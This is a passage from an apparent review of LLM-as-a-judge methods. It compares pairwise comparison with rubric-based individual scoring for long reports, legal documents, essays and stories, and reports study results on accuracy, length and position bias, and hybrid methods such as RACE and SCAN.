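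Experts' preferences vary too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked reports that six AI research tools had written on computer science questions. Two experts agreed on only 55.0% of pairs, partly because cases where only one of them called a tie counted as disagreements. One expert mostly preferred reports that were relevant and complete, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

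In the same study, an LLM judge's agreement with experts depended heavily on which expert judgement its scores were compared with. The judge scored how completely each report answered its question. Across 60 pairs of reports, its scores matched the expert's overall preference only 25.0% of the time, but the same scores matched that expert's rating of completeness 58.3% of the time. The experts' preferences also depended on things other than completeness, so checking the scores only against preferences would have wrongly suggested that the judge couldn't assess completeness.

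Constructed quality levels avoid these disagreements because the researchers decide the right order in advance. But the "better" version may also differ in ways unrelated to quality. If it is longer, for example, a judge that simply prefers longer documents will seem accurate.

A format can also match expert judgement because it leads the judge to make the same errors as the expert. If both use a rubric that omits persuasiveness, they may agree closely even though neither has assessed it. Similarly, when both compare reports side by side and tend to prefer the longer one, that shared preference will make them agree.

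### Legal documents at three levels of quality

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the formats using legal documents written to different levels of quality. They took 30 tasks from a collection that Harvey, a legal AI company, designed to resemble work at large US law firms. One task is to write counter-arguments to an opponent's brief, and another is to write a checklist of the steps needed to complete a share purchase. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for each task at three intended levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The instructions differed only in the level they requested for six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

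The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or chose the better document in each pair. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

| Result | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the higher-level document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
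| Spearman's rho with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pairwise comparison did better on both measures of accuracy and took less than half the time. The accuracy gap looks far larger in the correlations than in the win rates. The correlations are based on rankings that combine about 17 lawyers' judgements on each task, while the win rates are based on single judgements, with tied rubric scores counted as half a win.

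Combining judgements magnifies a small advantage. If 17 lawyers vote on a pair, the majority will be right about 93% of the time when each lawyer has a 66.9% chance of being right, but only about 64% of the time when each has a 54.2% chance. A 13-point gap between single judgements becomes a 29-point gap between panels. The actual results were similar. Across 30 tasks with three levels each, the combined comparisons put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels in the right order, while the combined rubric scores got 51 right. The win rates are a better guide for someone who plans to ask one expert once, because the correlation of 0.908 describes a large panel.

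The rubrics did badly because most individual criteria didn't separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that documents from different levels earned on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher-level document scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower. For example, excellent documents earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Score compression doesn't explain the poor results, because the lawyers' total scores were spread widely over the available range.

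One explanation is the content of the rubrics. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items concerned at least one of the six qualities that Claude had varied, but most of these were about completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether a document makes certain points can do little to distinguish documents that all make those points but differ in how well they argue them.

### LLM judges on the same documents

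Yang and colleagues also tested eight LLM judges, and all eight did better with pairwise comparison. The table shows the win rate of the higher-level document for the lawyers and for five of the LLM judges.

| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
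| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Four of these five judges were below 50% with the rubric, so they tended to give the lower-level document the higher score. GPT-5.4 did this because of the deductions that the rubrics prescribe for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. It awarded an average of 9.4 points to intermediate documents, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 and then 3.0. The totals were therefore about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the excellent documents last.

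The next table shows the share of the 30 tasks on which GPT-5.4 put each pair of levels in the intended order.

| Method | Good above intermediate | Excellent above good | Excellent above intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores | 50% | 23% | 37% |
| Rubric scores without deductions | 73% | 57% | 83% |
| Pairwise comparison | 87% | 57% | 70% |

Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores put 64 of the 90 pairs of levels in the right order, as many as its pairwise verdicts did. So its poor results with individual scoring seem to have come from the deductions, not from seeing one document at a time. But removing the lawyers' deductions raised the rubric's total only from 51 to 54, still far below the 82 for pairwise comparison.

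Ignoring deductions may be a mistake, because a document with more analysis has more room for errors. If Claude's "excellent" documents did contain more errors, GPT-5.4 was right to mark them down, and the intended order was partly wrong.

Comparing the judges' rankings with the lawyers' rankings tests more directly whether the judges match experts. For GPT-5.4, the average correlation was 0.375 with pairwise comparison and 0.200 with rubrics. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.611 and 0.242. However, each figure compares a judge with lawyers who used the same method, so the two formats are measured against different lawyer rankings. The lawyers' rubric rankings were only loosely related to the intended order, and a judge can't be expected to reproduce a ranking that is mostly noise.

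It is also surprising that the smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the lawyers better when comparing. One possible reason is that both the model and the lawyers respond to how a document looks. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each judge's preferences from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions reached 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4.

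### How much of the preference was for length?

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level document was the longer one, so a program that always picked the longer document would have beaten every judge in the study. The lawyers chose the longer document only about two-thirds of the time, so they didn't follow that rule, but length could still have influenced them.

To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent document and had Claude write a longer one at the lower level. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the original lower-level one had 1,200, the new one had about 2,800. The excellent documents' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now slightly preferred the lower-level documents.

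A simple model splits the original preference into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that doesn't. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and leaves Q alone:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, although the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%. The model predicts that the excellent document would have won 57.0% of the time if the documents had been equally long.

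That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, so most of pairwise comparison's lead may have been due to length. But the two figures come from different sets of documents, and the follow-up tested only comparisons, so it doesn't show how rubric scores would have changed.

Preferring the longer document isn't always a bias either. If some of Claude's extra 1,600 words were useful analysis, the new document was better than the one it replaced. In the original comparisons, the higher-level document won 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. So if the lawyers were rewarding length, they seem to have cared about which document was longer but not by how much.

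The reversal involved only lawyers, so we don't know how much Claude Opus 4.8's win rate of 89.0% depends on length. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in recent judges on MT-Bench, but those answers average only about 200 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 may also judge excellence by the same standards that an earlier Claude model followed when it wrote the documents.

The most experienced lawyers' results are another reason to doubt that the three document levels are a good measure of quality. Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience preferred the higher-level document in only 55.7% of comparisons, and their rubric scores ranked it higher 50.6% of the time. For lawyers with four to seven years' experience, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. But it could also mean that the levels don't match what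 senior lawyers consider good work, in which case a judge that recovered the levels perfectly would disagree with the people whose opinion matters most.

### Is it the format or the criteria?

The lawyers who compared documents made an overall choice, while those who scored documents followed a detailed rubric. The format and the criteria changed together, so the study can't show which made the difference. Separating their effects would take two more groups of lawyers, one giving each document a single overall score and the other using the rubric to choose between two documents.

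Nagl also objects that the rubrics hadn't been checked against graded answers, so they may have been poor. Nagl's other objection is that the constructed levels raise or lower all six qualities together, whereas real legal answers differ in which issues they deal with, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Nagl develops rubric-based judges and so has an interest in the outcome, but both points are reasonable. Yang and colleagues partly answer the second with an extra test on documents strong in some qualities and weak in others. GPT-5.4's win rates over 1,500 pairs were 58% with comparison and 45% with rubrics, a gap similar to the one in the main experiment.

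Law exams offer a better way to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the criteria. Nagl summarizes a study by Cope and colleagues (2026), who had GPT-5 grade 205 student answers from four US law school exams. With a plain prompt, its grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80. With the professor's rubric, the correlations rose to 0.78 to 0.93. When GPT-5 used the same rubric to compare answers in pairs, it did no better than when it scored them individually. Using professors' grades as the standard may have favoured the rubric, though, since professors presumably grade by the criteria in their rubrics.

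Good criteria can bring individual scores very close to those of human graders. In a study of German public law exams that Nagl also cites, GPT-5's agreement with the instructor rose from 0.58 to 0.91 when it was given a sample solution and a grading scheme, matching the agreement between the instructor and the teaching assistants. But the study had only 16 of these exams. On a larger set of criminal law papers, the same additions raised GPT-5's agreement from 0.31 to just 0.60 and made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

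Kim and Jo's essay experiment supports the same conclusion when the two sets of essays are considered separately. Overall, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more when it compared essays than when it scored them with a rubric. The table shows the average agreement for each set, calculated from the published figures for traits such as organization and style.

| Essays | GPT-4, rubric scores | GPT-4, pairwise comparison | Two human raters |
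|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 7, about 250 words | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Grade 10, about 650 words | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Nearly all the benefit of comparison came from the shorter essays. On the longer ones, both formats agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and rubric scoring was slightly ahead on ideas, voice and conventions, three of the six traits.

The rubrics may explain the difference, since they used about 66 words to describe each trait for the shorter essays and about 543 for the longer ones. However, when Kim and Jo had GPT-4 expand the short rubric, its agreement with the raters barely changed (0.40 or 0.44, depending on the method). The shorter essays also had only four possible scores, compared with six for the longer ones, and the coarser scale may have hidden more of what GPT-4 detected. The test sets were small, so some of the difference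 could be chance. Nagl cites another essay study in which pairwise ranking did beat individual scoring, so the essay studies don't settle which format is better.

### Market reports and research reports

The council's bus reports probably have more in common with business reports than with student essays. In *MARGEN*, Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a system that analyses Amazon sales data and writes market reports with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had the same model judge 20 of the reports in both formats. For individual scoring, it rated each report from 1 to 10 on overall quality and on five criteria, such as clarity and how well the data supported the conclusions. For pairwise comparison, it judged each pair several times. A report got 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and its final score was the average.

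All the individual scores fell between 6.5 and 8.25, another case of score compression. The correlation between the two formats was 0.43, just short of statistical significance. A judge can therefore rank the same 20 reports quite differently depending on whether it scores them individually or compares them in pairs.

Two human reviewers also scored the reports, and the average of their overall scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the pairwise results. This is more impressive because the reviewers had rated each report on its own, a method that is, if anything, closer to individual scoring. The reports were also hard to tell apart because the system had written them all from the same instructions.

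A good result for pairwise comparison isn't evidence that it beats individual scoring, and this sample is too small to settle the question. With 20 reports, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even if individual scoring had reached only 0.3, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Koshkin and colleagues also used pairwise comparison to check their model's own scores, which doesn't require agreement with human judges. Their system uses the same model to review and revise each report, and the review scores rose with each round until they reached 10 out of 10. The researchers suspected that an expectation of improvement might be raising the scores. So they had the model compare earlier and later versions without saying which was which, and it still preferred the later ones.

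When Koshkin and colleagues chose to test both formats, two earlier studies of scientific writing pointed in different directions. Lu and colleagues (2024), who built a system called the AI Scientist, claimed that an LLM agreed with human reviewers of scientific papers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found LLMs poorly calibrated for scoring free-form text and used pairwise comparison instead. Koshkin and colleagues adopted pairwise comparison for most of their results.

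Pairwise comparison also did well in a newer test on research reports. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 compare reports that an AI system had written about its own experiments. They also had 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise judge 10 pairs of reports, with five people judging each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the majority of the experts on eight of the 10 pairs.

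A judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other if it is less erratic than they are. Suppose that each expert has a 70% chance of picking the report that most experts would prefer. Two experts will then agree 58% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A judge that always picked the report most experts would prefer would agree with a single expert 70% of the time. By this simple estimate, GPT-5.5's 68% agreement is close to the best possible. However, the 95% interval is wide, from 54% to 80%, because there were only 10 pairs.

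Individual scoring has also matched expert judgement nearly as often as experts agree with each other. Hwang and colleagues had the judge score each research report on four qualities and averaged the scores. The report with the higher average matched the expert's preference in 51.6% of cases, while experts agreed with each other in 55.0%. Six other judges or settings gave similar results, from 51.5% to 57.1%. These percentages look lower than GPT-5.5's because the experts could call a tie, which added another way to disagree. The studies also used different reports and judges, so comparing their results can't show which format is better.

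The choice of experts matters as well. Hwang and colleagues found that the judge's overall scores matched experts' preferences in 65.0% of pairs when the questions were in or near the experts' fields, but in 57.3% when the experts had written the questions, on topics they knew intimately. The questions and one of the research tools differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an LLM judge is a better stand-in for a well-informed reader than for a specialist. If the council tested its judge against a general civil engineer, it might overestimate how well the judge would match an expert on electric buses.

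### How accurate are judges on very long documents?

Most tests of LLM judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. To test judges on longer work, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) assembles six sets of documents with expert verdicts. The documents include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and stories, and average about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words.

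Eight judges, each tested with up to four kinds of prompt, averaged 56.4% accuracy on tasks where guessing would often get about 50%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference such as an expert's report or a correct answer, reached 67.4%. Accuracy fell as documents got longer in three of the six sets but not in the others, so length alone doesn't explain the poor results.

The judges used only one format on each set, so the results can't show which format works better for long documents. Adding a rubric helped on some sets but not on others. It raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports, which the judges scored individually, and from 41.8% to 47.9% on another. In the two sets that used pairwise comparison, a rubric made almost no difference for stories (57.7% and 57.8%) and lowered accuracy for medical reviews from 51.6% to 47.6%.

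Because the subject matter differed too, the results don't establish that rubrics suit individual scoring better. The rubric may also have produced fewer ties on research reports, where a tied score counted as an error unless the experts had also tied the two reports.

Superficial features still influenced the judges when they scored responses individually. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response, about 12,000 tokens long, covered a lot of general material on the software but gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Another user asked about a specific new feature of a company's software, and the response described a different feature with a similar name. Qwen3-Max scored it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

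Position bias was severe in some of the pairwise tests. The table shows how often swapping the order reversed the judge's preference.

| Judge | Stories | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge when the order of the documents was swapped, but it was less accurate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on stories. Averaged over both orders, Kimi-K2.6 agreed with the experts 55.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%. In these averages, a pair counts as half right if the judge's preference reversed with the order. Assuming there were no ties or failed replies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on about 72% of the pairs where it kept its preference, compared with about 57% for Kimi-K2.6, but it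 kept its preference on far fewer pairs.

### Creative writing

Stories are hard to judge in either format because readers disagree about them so much. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on individual scores in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. They studied whether models write worse stories when a user reveals the instructions a few at a time instead of all at once. LLM judges scored 1,920 stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and three people rated 100 of them.

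The judges and the people mostly agreed that stories were better when the instructions were given all at once rather than gradually. Structure scores rose by 0.48 points with the judges and 0.53 with the people, craft scores by 0.25 and 0.46, and scores for genre fit by 0.23 and 0.35. They differed on originality, where the judges slightly preferred the stories with gradual instructions and the people leaned the other way, though that leaning could be due to chance.

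This result is not directly comparable with the 57.7% accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for pairwise comparison of stories, although it looks much better. It concerns the average difference between two large groups of stories, where errors on single stories mostly cancel out, whereas the 57.7% concerns which of two particular stories an expert prefers. The people in the first study also saw two stories side by side while rating them, so even their individual ratings were partly comparisons.

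## Can one procedure combine the strengths of both?

Individual scoring needs few calls and can't produce cycles, while pairwise comparison often picks up differences that individual scores miss. *TrustJudge* and averaging over token probabilities improve the two formats without merging them. Other methods compare documents at one stage and score or assess them individually at another, and differ mainly in when the comparison happens. The table counts all calls to language models, with each pair compared in one order.

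| When comparison happens | What the judge sees at the end | Calls to rank 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| During scoring, against a fixed reference | One report and the reference | About 40, plus a few to set criteria |
| After writing separate notes | Notes on two reports | 20 for notes, 190 for choices |
| Before scoring, to find criteria | One report, the criteria and a baseline answer | 20, plus about 6 for preparation |
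| During training | One report | 20, once training is finished |

### Scoring against a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks for AI tools that search the web and write long reports. In early tests, the judge read reports one at a time and gave nearly all of them high scores. To fix this, a method called RACE gives the judge a reference report to compare with each report it scores.

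The judge first reads the task and decides how much weight to give four qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights. For each quality, the judge then writes criteria that suit the task and gives each one a weight. For the bus reports, one criterion might be whether the report works out the cost of the charging depot. Finally, the judge reads the report and the reference together and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weights turn these scores into one total for each document, and the final score is the report's share of the two totals:

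final score = report / (report + reference)

One example in the RACE prompts is about investing in chargers for electric cars. It gives comprehensiveness a weight of 0.30, insight 0.35, instruction following 0.20 and readability 0.15. Suppose that a bus report averages 6, 7, 8 and 8 on these qualities and the reference averages 8, 8, 9 and 8:

report: 0.30 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.20 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 7.05

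reference: 0.30 × 8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.20 × 9 + 0.15 × 8 = 8.20

final score: 7.05 / (7.05 + 8.20) = 0.462

The benchmark multiplies this by 100, so the report gets 46.2. A score of 50 would mean that it was as good as the reference. The ratio removes some, but not all, of the effect of a generous judge. If the judge gave both documents one more point, the score would rise to 46.7.

To test RACE, Du and colleagues had experts score reports that four tools wrote for 50 tasks in Chinese. Three experts read each report, which took 225 hours in total. The table shows how often each method ranked two reports on the same task in the same order as the experts did. It also gives Spearman's rho within a task, for the 37 tasks on which the experts agreed reasonably well.

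| Method | Agreement on pairs | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Plain individual scoring | 58.89% | 0.44 |
| RACE without the reference | 66.56% | 0.51 |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.33% | 0.58 |
| RACE with the two documents in reverse order | 69.56% | 0.55 |
| RACE without weights | 71.11% | 0.58 |
| Full RACE | 71.33% | 0.59 |

RACE beat plain scoring by 12.4 percentage points. Adding criteria and weights contributed 7.7 points, and then adding the reference contributed another 4.8, or about 14 of the 300 pairs. The weights made almost no difference. The criteria may have helped partly by breaking ties, because a tied score counted as an error unless the experts had also tied the reports, and totals over many criteria rarely tie.

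RACE also agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other (68.44%), but its scores were compared with the average of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's opinion. Plain scoring was already enough to compare the four tools overall, since its average scores for them correlated at 0.989 with the experts' averages.

The reference reduces score compression, and the final scores can't form cycles. But the judge still reads two documents together, so position bias and distractor features can affect its scores. Reversing the documents lowered agreement by 1.8 points. RACE normally keeps the order fixed, so position bias pushes every report's score in the same direction and mostly cancels out in a ranking. It still shifts the point at which a report counts as equal to the reference.

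The choice of reference matters too. Du and colleagues took their references from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The same Google tool then scored highest among the tools, at 48.88, ahead of OpenAI's at 46.98. A tool should score near 50 when its reports are compared with other reports from the same tool. The judge may also have favoured writing from its own model family, which this test can't rule out.

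Newer systems now beat the reference. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a RACE score of 53.08 for its research system, which means that the system's totals were about 13% higher than the reference's. This leaves little room for higher scores. If the judge gives the reference 9 out of 10, a perfect report scores only 10 / 19, or 52.6. A better report can score higher than that only if the judge gives the reference a lower mark when it sees the two together.

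*DeepResearch Bench* also changed its judge in May 2026, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.5 because Google was about to retire the older model, according to the project's GitHub page (Ayanami0730). The three models considered as replacements agreed with the experts about 70–72% of the time, roughly the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. Disagreement among the experts may be limiting the agreement rate.

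RACE is cheap compared with judging every pair. Each report needs one call to strip out its citations, which can distort the scores, and one to score it beside the reference. Generating the criteria takes a few more calls per task, but every report on that task can share them. Du and colleagues report an average cost of $0.13 per query with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini agreed with the experts almost as often (70.89%) for $0.04.

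### Writing notes first, then choosing

A judge could also assess each document separately and then compare only the assessments, much as PREPAIR does. An experiment from August 2026 shows what can go wrong when the assessments replace the documents.

In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested four procedures on 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences, drawn equally from three datasets: HelpSteer3 (chatbot conversations), FeedbackQA (passages that answer a question) and CoVal (prompts with several ranked responses). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged every pair in both orders with each procedure, making 24,000 judgements in total. Both models reasoned before answering.

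In the ordinary procedure, the judge read both answers, explained its reasoning and chose A, B or a tie. In the structured one, it first listed criteria and exact evidence from both answers, then chose in the same call. The "evidence lock" split this into two calls. In the first, the judge read both answers and wrote notes on their strengths and errors without naming a winner. In the second, it chose from the notes alone, without the answers or the original question. In the "pointwise lock", the judge assessed each answer in a separate call, then chose between the two assessments in a third.

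The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human preference and how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. Some of the swap figures are calculated from published differences.

| Procedure | Calls | Agreement, Claude | Agreement, GPT-5 | Changed by swap, Claude | Changed by swap, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Structured | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9% | 8% |
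| Evidence lock | 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% |
| Pointwise lock | 3 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% |

The structured procedure, which asked for evidence, was about as accurate as ordinary comparison. Agreement fell only when the model made its final judgment without seeing the answers. It was lowest when the notes were written separately, at 8.0 points below ordinary comparison for Claude and 6.5 below for GPT-5. Writing separate notes also took more than five times as many output tokens with Claude.

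This is probably because notes leave out details, and a judge who can't return to the document can't recover them. A judge reading the first bus report alone might not mention the depot calculation, because nothing suggests that the other report lacks one. A second model checked Claude's explanations against the reasons people had given for their preferences. The explanations included the decisive reason in 73.4% of ordinary comparisons, 65.2% of those with the evidence lock and 62.1% of those with the pointwise lock.

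Other explanations remain possible because the locked procedures added a call, froze the notes and removed both the answers and the question all at once. Showing the final judge the question along with the notes might have recovered part of the loss. Some of the extra inconsistency may also be random variation rather than position bias. Neither model ran at a temperature of zero, so notes could differ from one run to the next, and Singh didn't repeat comparisons in the same order to measure this.

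In these results, the loss from using notes was not larger for longer documents. HelpSteer3 had the longest answers, with a median of about 3,100 characters per pair, and the smallest losses from the evidence lock, 2.4 points with Claude and 4.2 with GPT-5. On CoVal, where the median was about 1,000 characters, the losses were 3.8 and 7.2 points. Even the longest of these answers are short compared with a twelve-page report.

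PREPAIR's gains came from weaker judges and pairs designed to mislead, so they don't contradict these results. Separate notes may protect an easily distracted judge, but with current judges and ordinary documents they seem to remove more useful information than bias. A safer version would give the final judge both the notes and the full documents, although Singh didn't test that. It would still need a call for every pair, and its verdicts could still form cycles.

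### Finding the criteria by comparison

Comparison can also come before scoring, to find out which qualities to score. *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that pairwise comparison works well because it reveals the differences that matter, whereas a judge that reads a single answer has nothing to compare it with.

Their method has three other models answer the question first. The judge compares these three answers and turns the differences into a list of criteria, with weights that add up to 100. It then scores each answer under test individually, from 1 to 3 in whole points on each criterion, so the weighted total runs from 100 to 300. The prompt also includes a baseline answer by GPT-4o and the judge's earlier assessment of it, as a guide to what the scores mean.

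For the bus question, suppose one of the three trial reports works out the cost of the depot and the other two ignore it. The judge might then add a depot criterion with a weight of 20, which would give 60 points to a report that handles the depot fully and 20 to one that leaves it out. A judge writing criteria from the question alone might never have thought of the depot, though comparing the trial reports wouldn't help if all three ignored it.

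Wang and colleagues tested each part of the method on 636 pairs with human preferences, using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain individual scoring | 56.9% |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 61.3% |
| Criteria from three answers by one model | 59.7% |
| Criteria from answers by three different models | 64.7% |
| The same, plus the baseline answer | 69.6% |

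Criteria drawn from three different models' answers beat criteria drawn from the question alone by 3.3 points. Answers from a single model gave slightly worse criteria than the question did, probably because they were too similar to reveal much. The baseline answer gave the largest single gain, 5.0 points, which means much of the method's success comes from scoring against a reference, as RACE does.

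The 69.6% is also the highest of six results. The researchers showed the judge the same three models' answers in six different orders, and accuracy ranged from 66.1% to 69.6%, with an average of 67.7%. Changing the order therefore shifted accuracy by about as much as comparing the answers improved it. Adding a fourth model lowered accuracy to 66.2%, and adding a fifth lowered it to 64.5%.

The full method still clearly beat plain scoring with every judge. Accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 61.2% to 72.0% with GPT-4.1. On two other datasets, where the judge had to find the best of several answers, the gains were 19.0 and 3.2 points. Some of the improvement may again come from breaking ties, since a weighted total between 100 and 300 ties less often than a score from 1 to 10. The main comparison also left out pairwise judging, so it doesn't show how much of pairwise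 comparison's advantage the method captures.

The judge never sees two of the reports under test together, so their order can't affect the result, and the scores can't form a cycle. The judge may still be too generous or reward a confident tone, particularly if one of its criteria is about style. The preparation takes about six calls: three trial answers, one comparison, one baseline answer and one assessment of it. But for long research reports, writing the trial answers could take more compute than all the judging.

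### Training on pairs, scoring one document at a time

Developers can also use comparisons only during training. They train a model on pairs and then use it to score single documents, so each new document needs only one call. However, a model can learn to choose the better of two documents without learning to rate how good either one is.

*Pair2Score* (Hallaç and Oğul, May 2026) tried this with 3,911 essays by learners of English, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. It used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with an added component that outputs a number directly instead of writing one as text.

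In the first stage, the model gives each of two essays a number, s, and training pushes the better essay's number above the other's. The quantity that training minimizes is:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(s_better − s_worse))

The loss is 0.69 if the two numbers are equal, 0.13 if the better essay's number is 2 higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The model processes each essay separately, so this stage has no position bias. In the second stage, the model continues training on the actual scores.

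Hallaç and Oğul compared eight versions of this procedure with a model trained only on scores. They divided the essays into five groups and tested on each group in turn for each of the three traits, which made 15 tests. The best of the eight versions in each test beat the scores-only model 11 times. But choosing the best version after seeing the results favors the procedure. If all nine models were equally good and varied independently, the best of the eight would beat the scores-only model in about 13 of the 15 tests by chance.

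Using one version throughout is fairer, so the table shows the one with the highest average. That version trained on about 3,000 pairs in a single pass and gave the second stage the first stage's fixed summary of each essay. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones.

| Trait | Scores only | Pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.679 | 0.682 |
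| Vocabulary | 0.614 | 0.620 |
| Syntax | 0.647 | 0.632 |

This version was slightly ahead on two traits but behind by more on the third, and it won only 7 of the 15 tests. The experiment gives little reason to train on pairs first. One pass through the pairs usually worked better than several, by an average of 0.002 to 0.017. Across 120 runs, the model's accuracy on pairs had almost no correlation (0.05) with its later accuracy on scores.

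The pairs may have helped so little because they contained no new information. Hallaç and Oğul made them from the same scores that the second stage used. Direct comparisons by teachers might have captured differences that the scores missed, but the experiment didn't include any.

In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026), Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues create new pairs instead. They train a small judge to decide whether a response meets a criterion, yes or no. They start from the problem that ordinary training examples differ in too many ways at once. If a long, formal response passes and a short, casual one fails, the model can't learn which difference decided the result.

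For each response in the training data, another model writes a new response to the same question that should get the opposite verdict. For example, one original response gave advice on pickpocketing a stranger, and its counterpart was a refusal. A third model then compares the two in both orders, and the pair stays in the data only if that model reaches the expected verdict both times. The small judge, Qwen3-8B, is trained on the original responses and the pairs together, but in use it judges one response at a time.

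The researchers trained a separate version for each of six criteria, such as whether a response contains criminal content or made-up facts. The table shows the average macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight.

| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Individual responses only | 87.9 |
| Two separately trained models, merged | 86.6 |
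| Individual responses and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone barely helped, which supports the idea that choosing between two responses doesn't teach a judge where the pass mark is. Adding pairs to individual training raised the average by 2.5 points. The combined training did better on all six criteria, by 0.9 points on safety and 4.7 points on made-up facts.

Earlier work on the judge model Prometheus 2 had found that merging two separately trained models beat training one model on both kinds of data. Zangooei and colleagues explain the opposite result with the shape of the two training losses. In a simplified version with one adjustable number in the model, let θ₁ be its best value for individual judging and θ₂ its best value for pairs. Let h₁ and h₂ measure how sharply each loss rises as the number moves away from its best value, and let w be the share of individual examples.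 Training on both leads to:

θ = (w·h₁·θ₁ + (1 − w)·h₂·θ₂) / (w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂)

Suppose this number controls how much length affects the judge's verdicts. If the two responses in each pair are about equally long, the pairs contain little evidence about length, so h₂ is small. With θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 10, h₁ = 9, h₂ = 1 and w = 0.5, combined training gives 1. Merging the two models equally gives 5, so an almost arbitrary value learned from the pairs distorts the individual judge.

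The theory implies two conditions for pairs to be useful. A good individual judge should already do well on the pairs, so that training on them doesn't pull the judge away from what it has learned, and the pairs should be most informative about the criterion itself. Pairs that differ only on the criterion should meet both conditions. The results are consistent with this, but the researchers didn't measure the curvature of the losses, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

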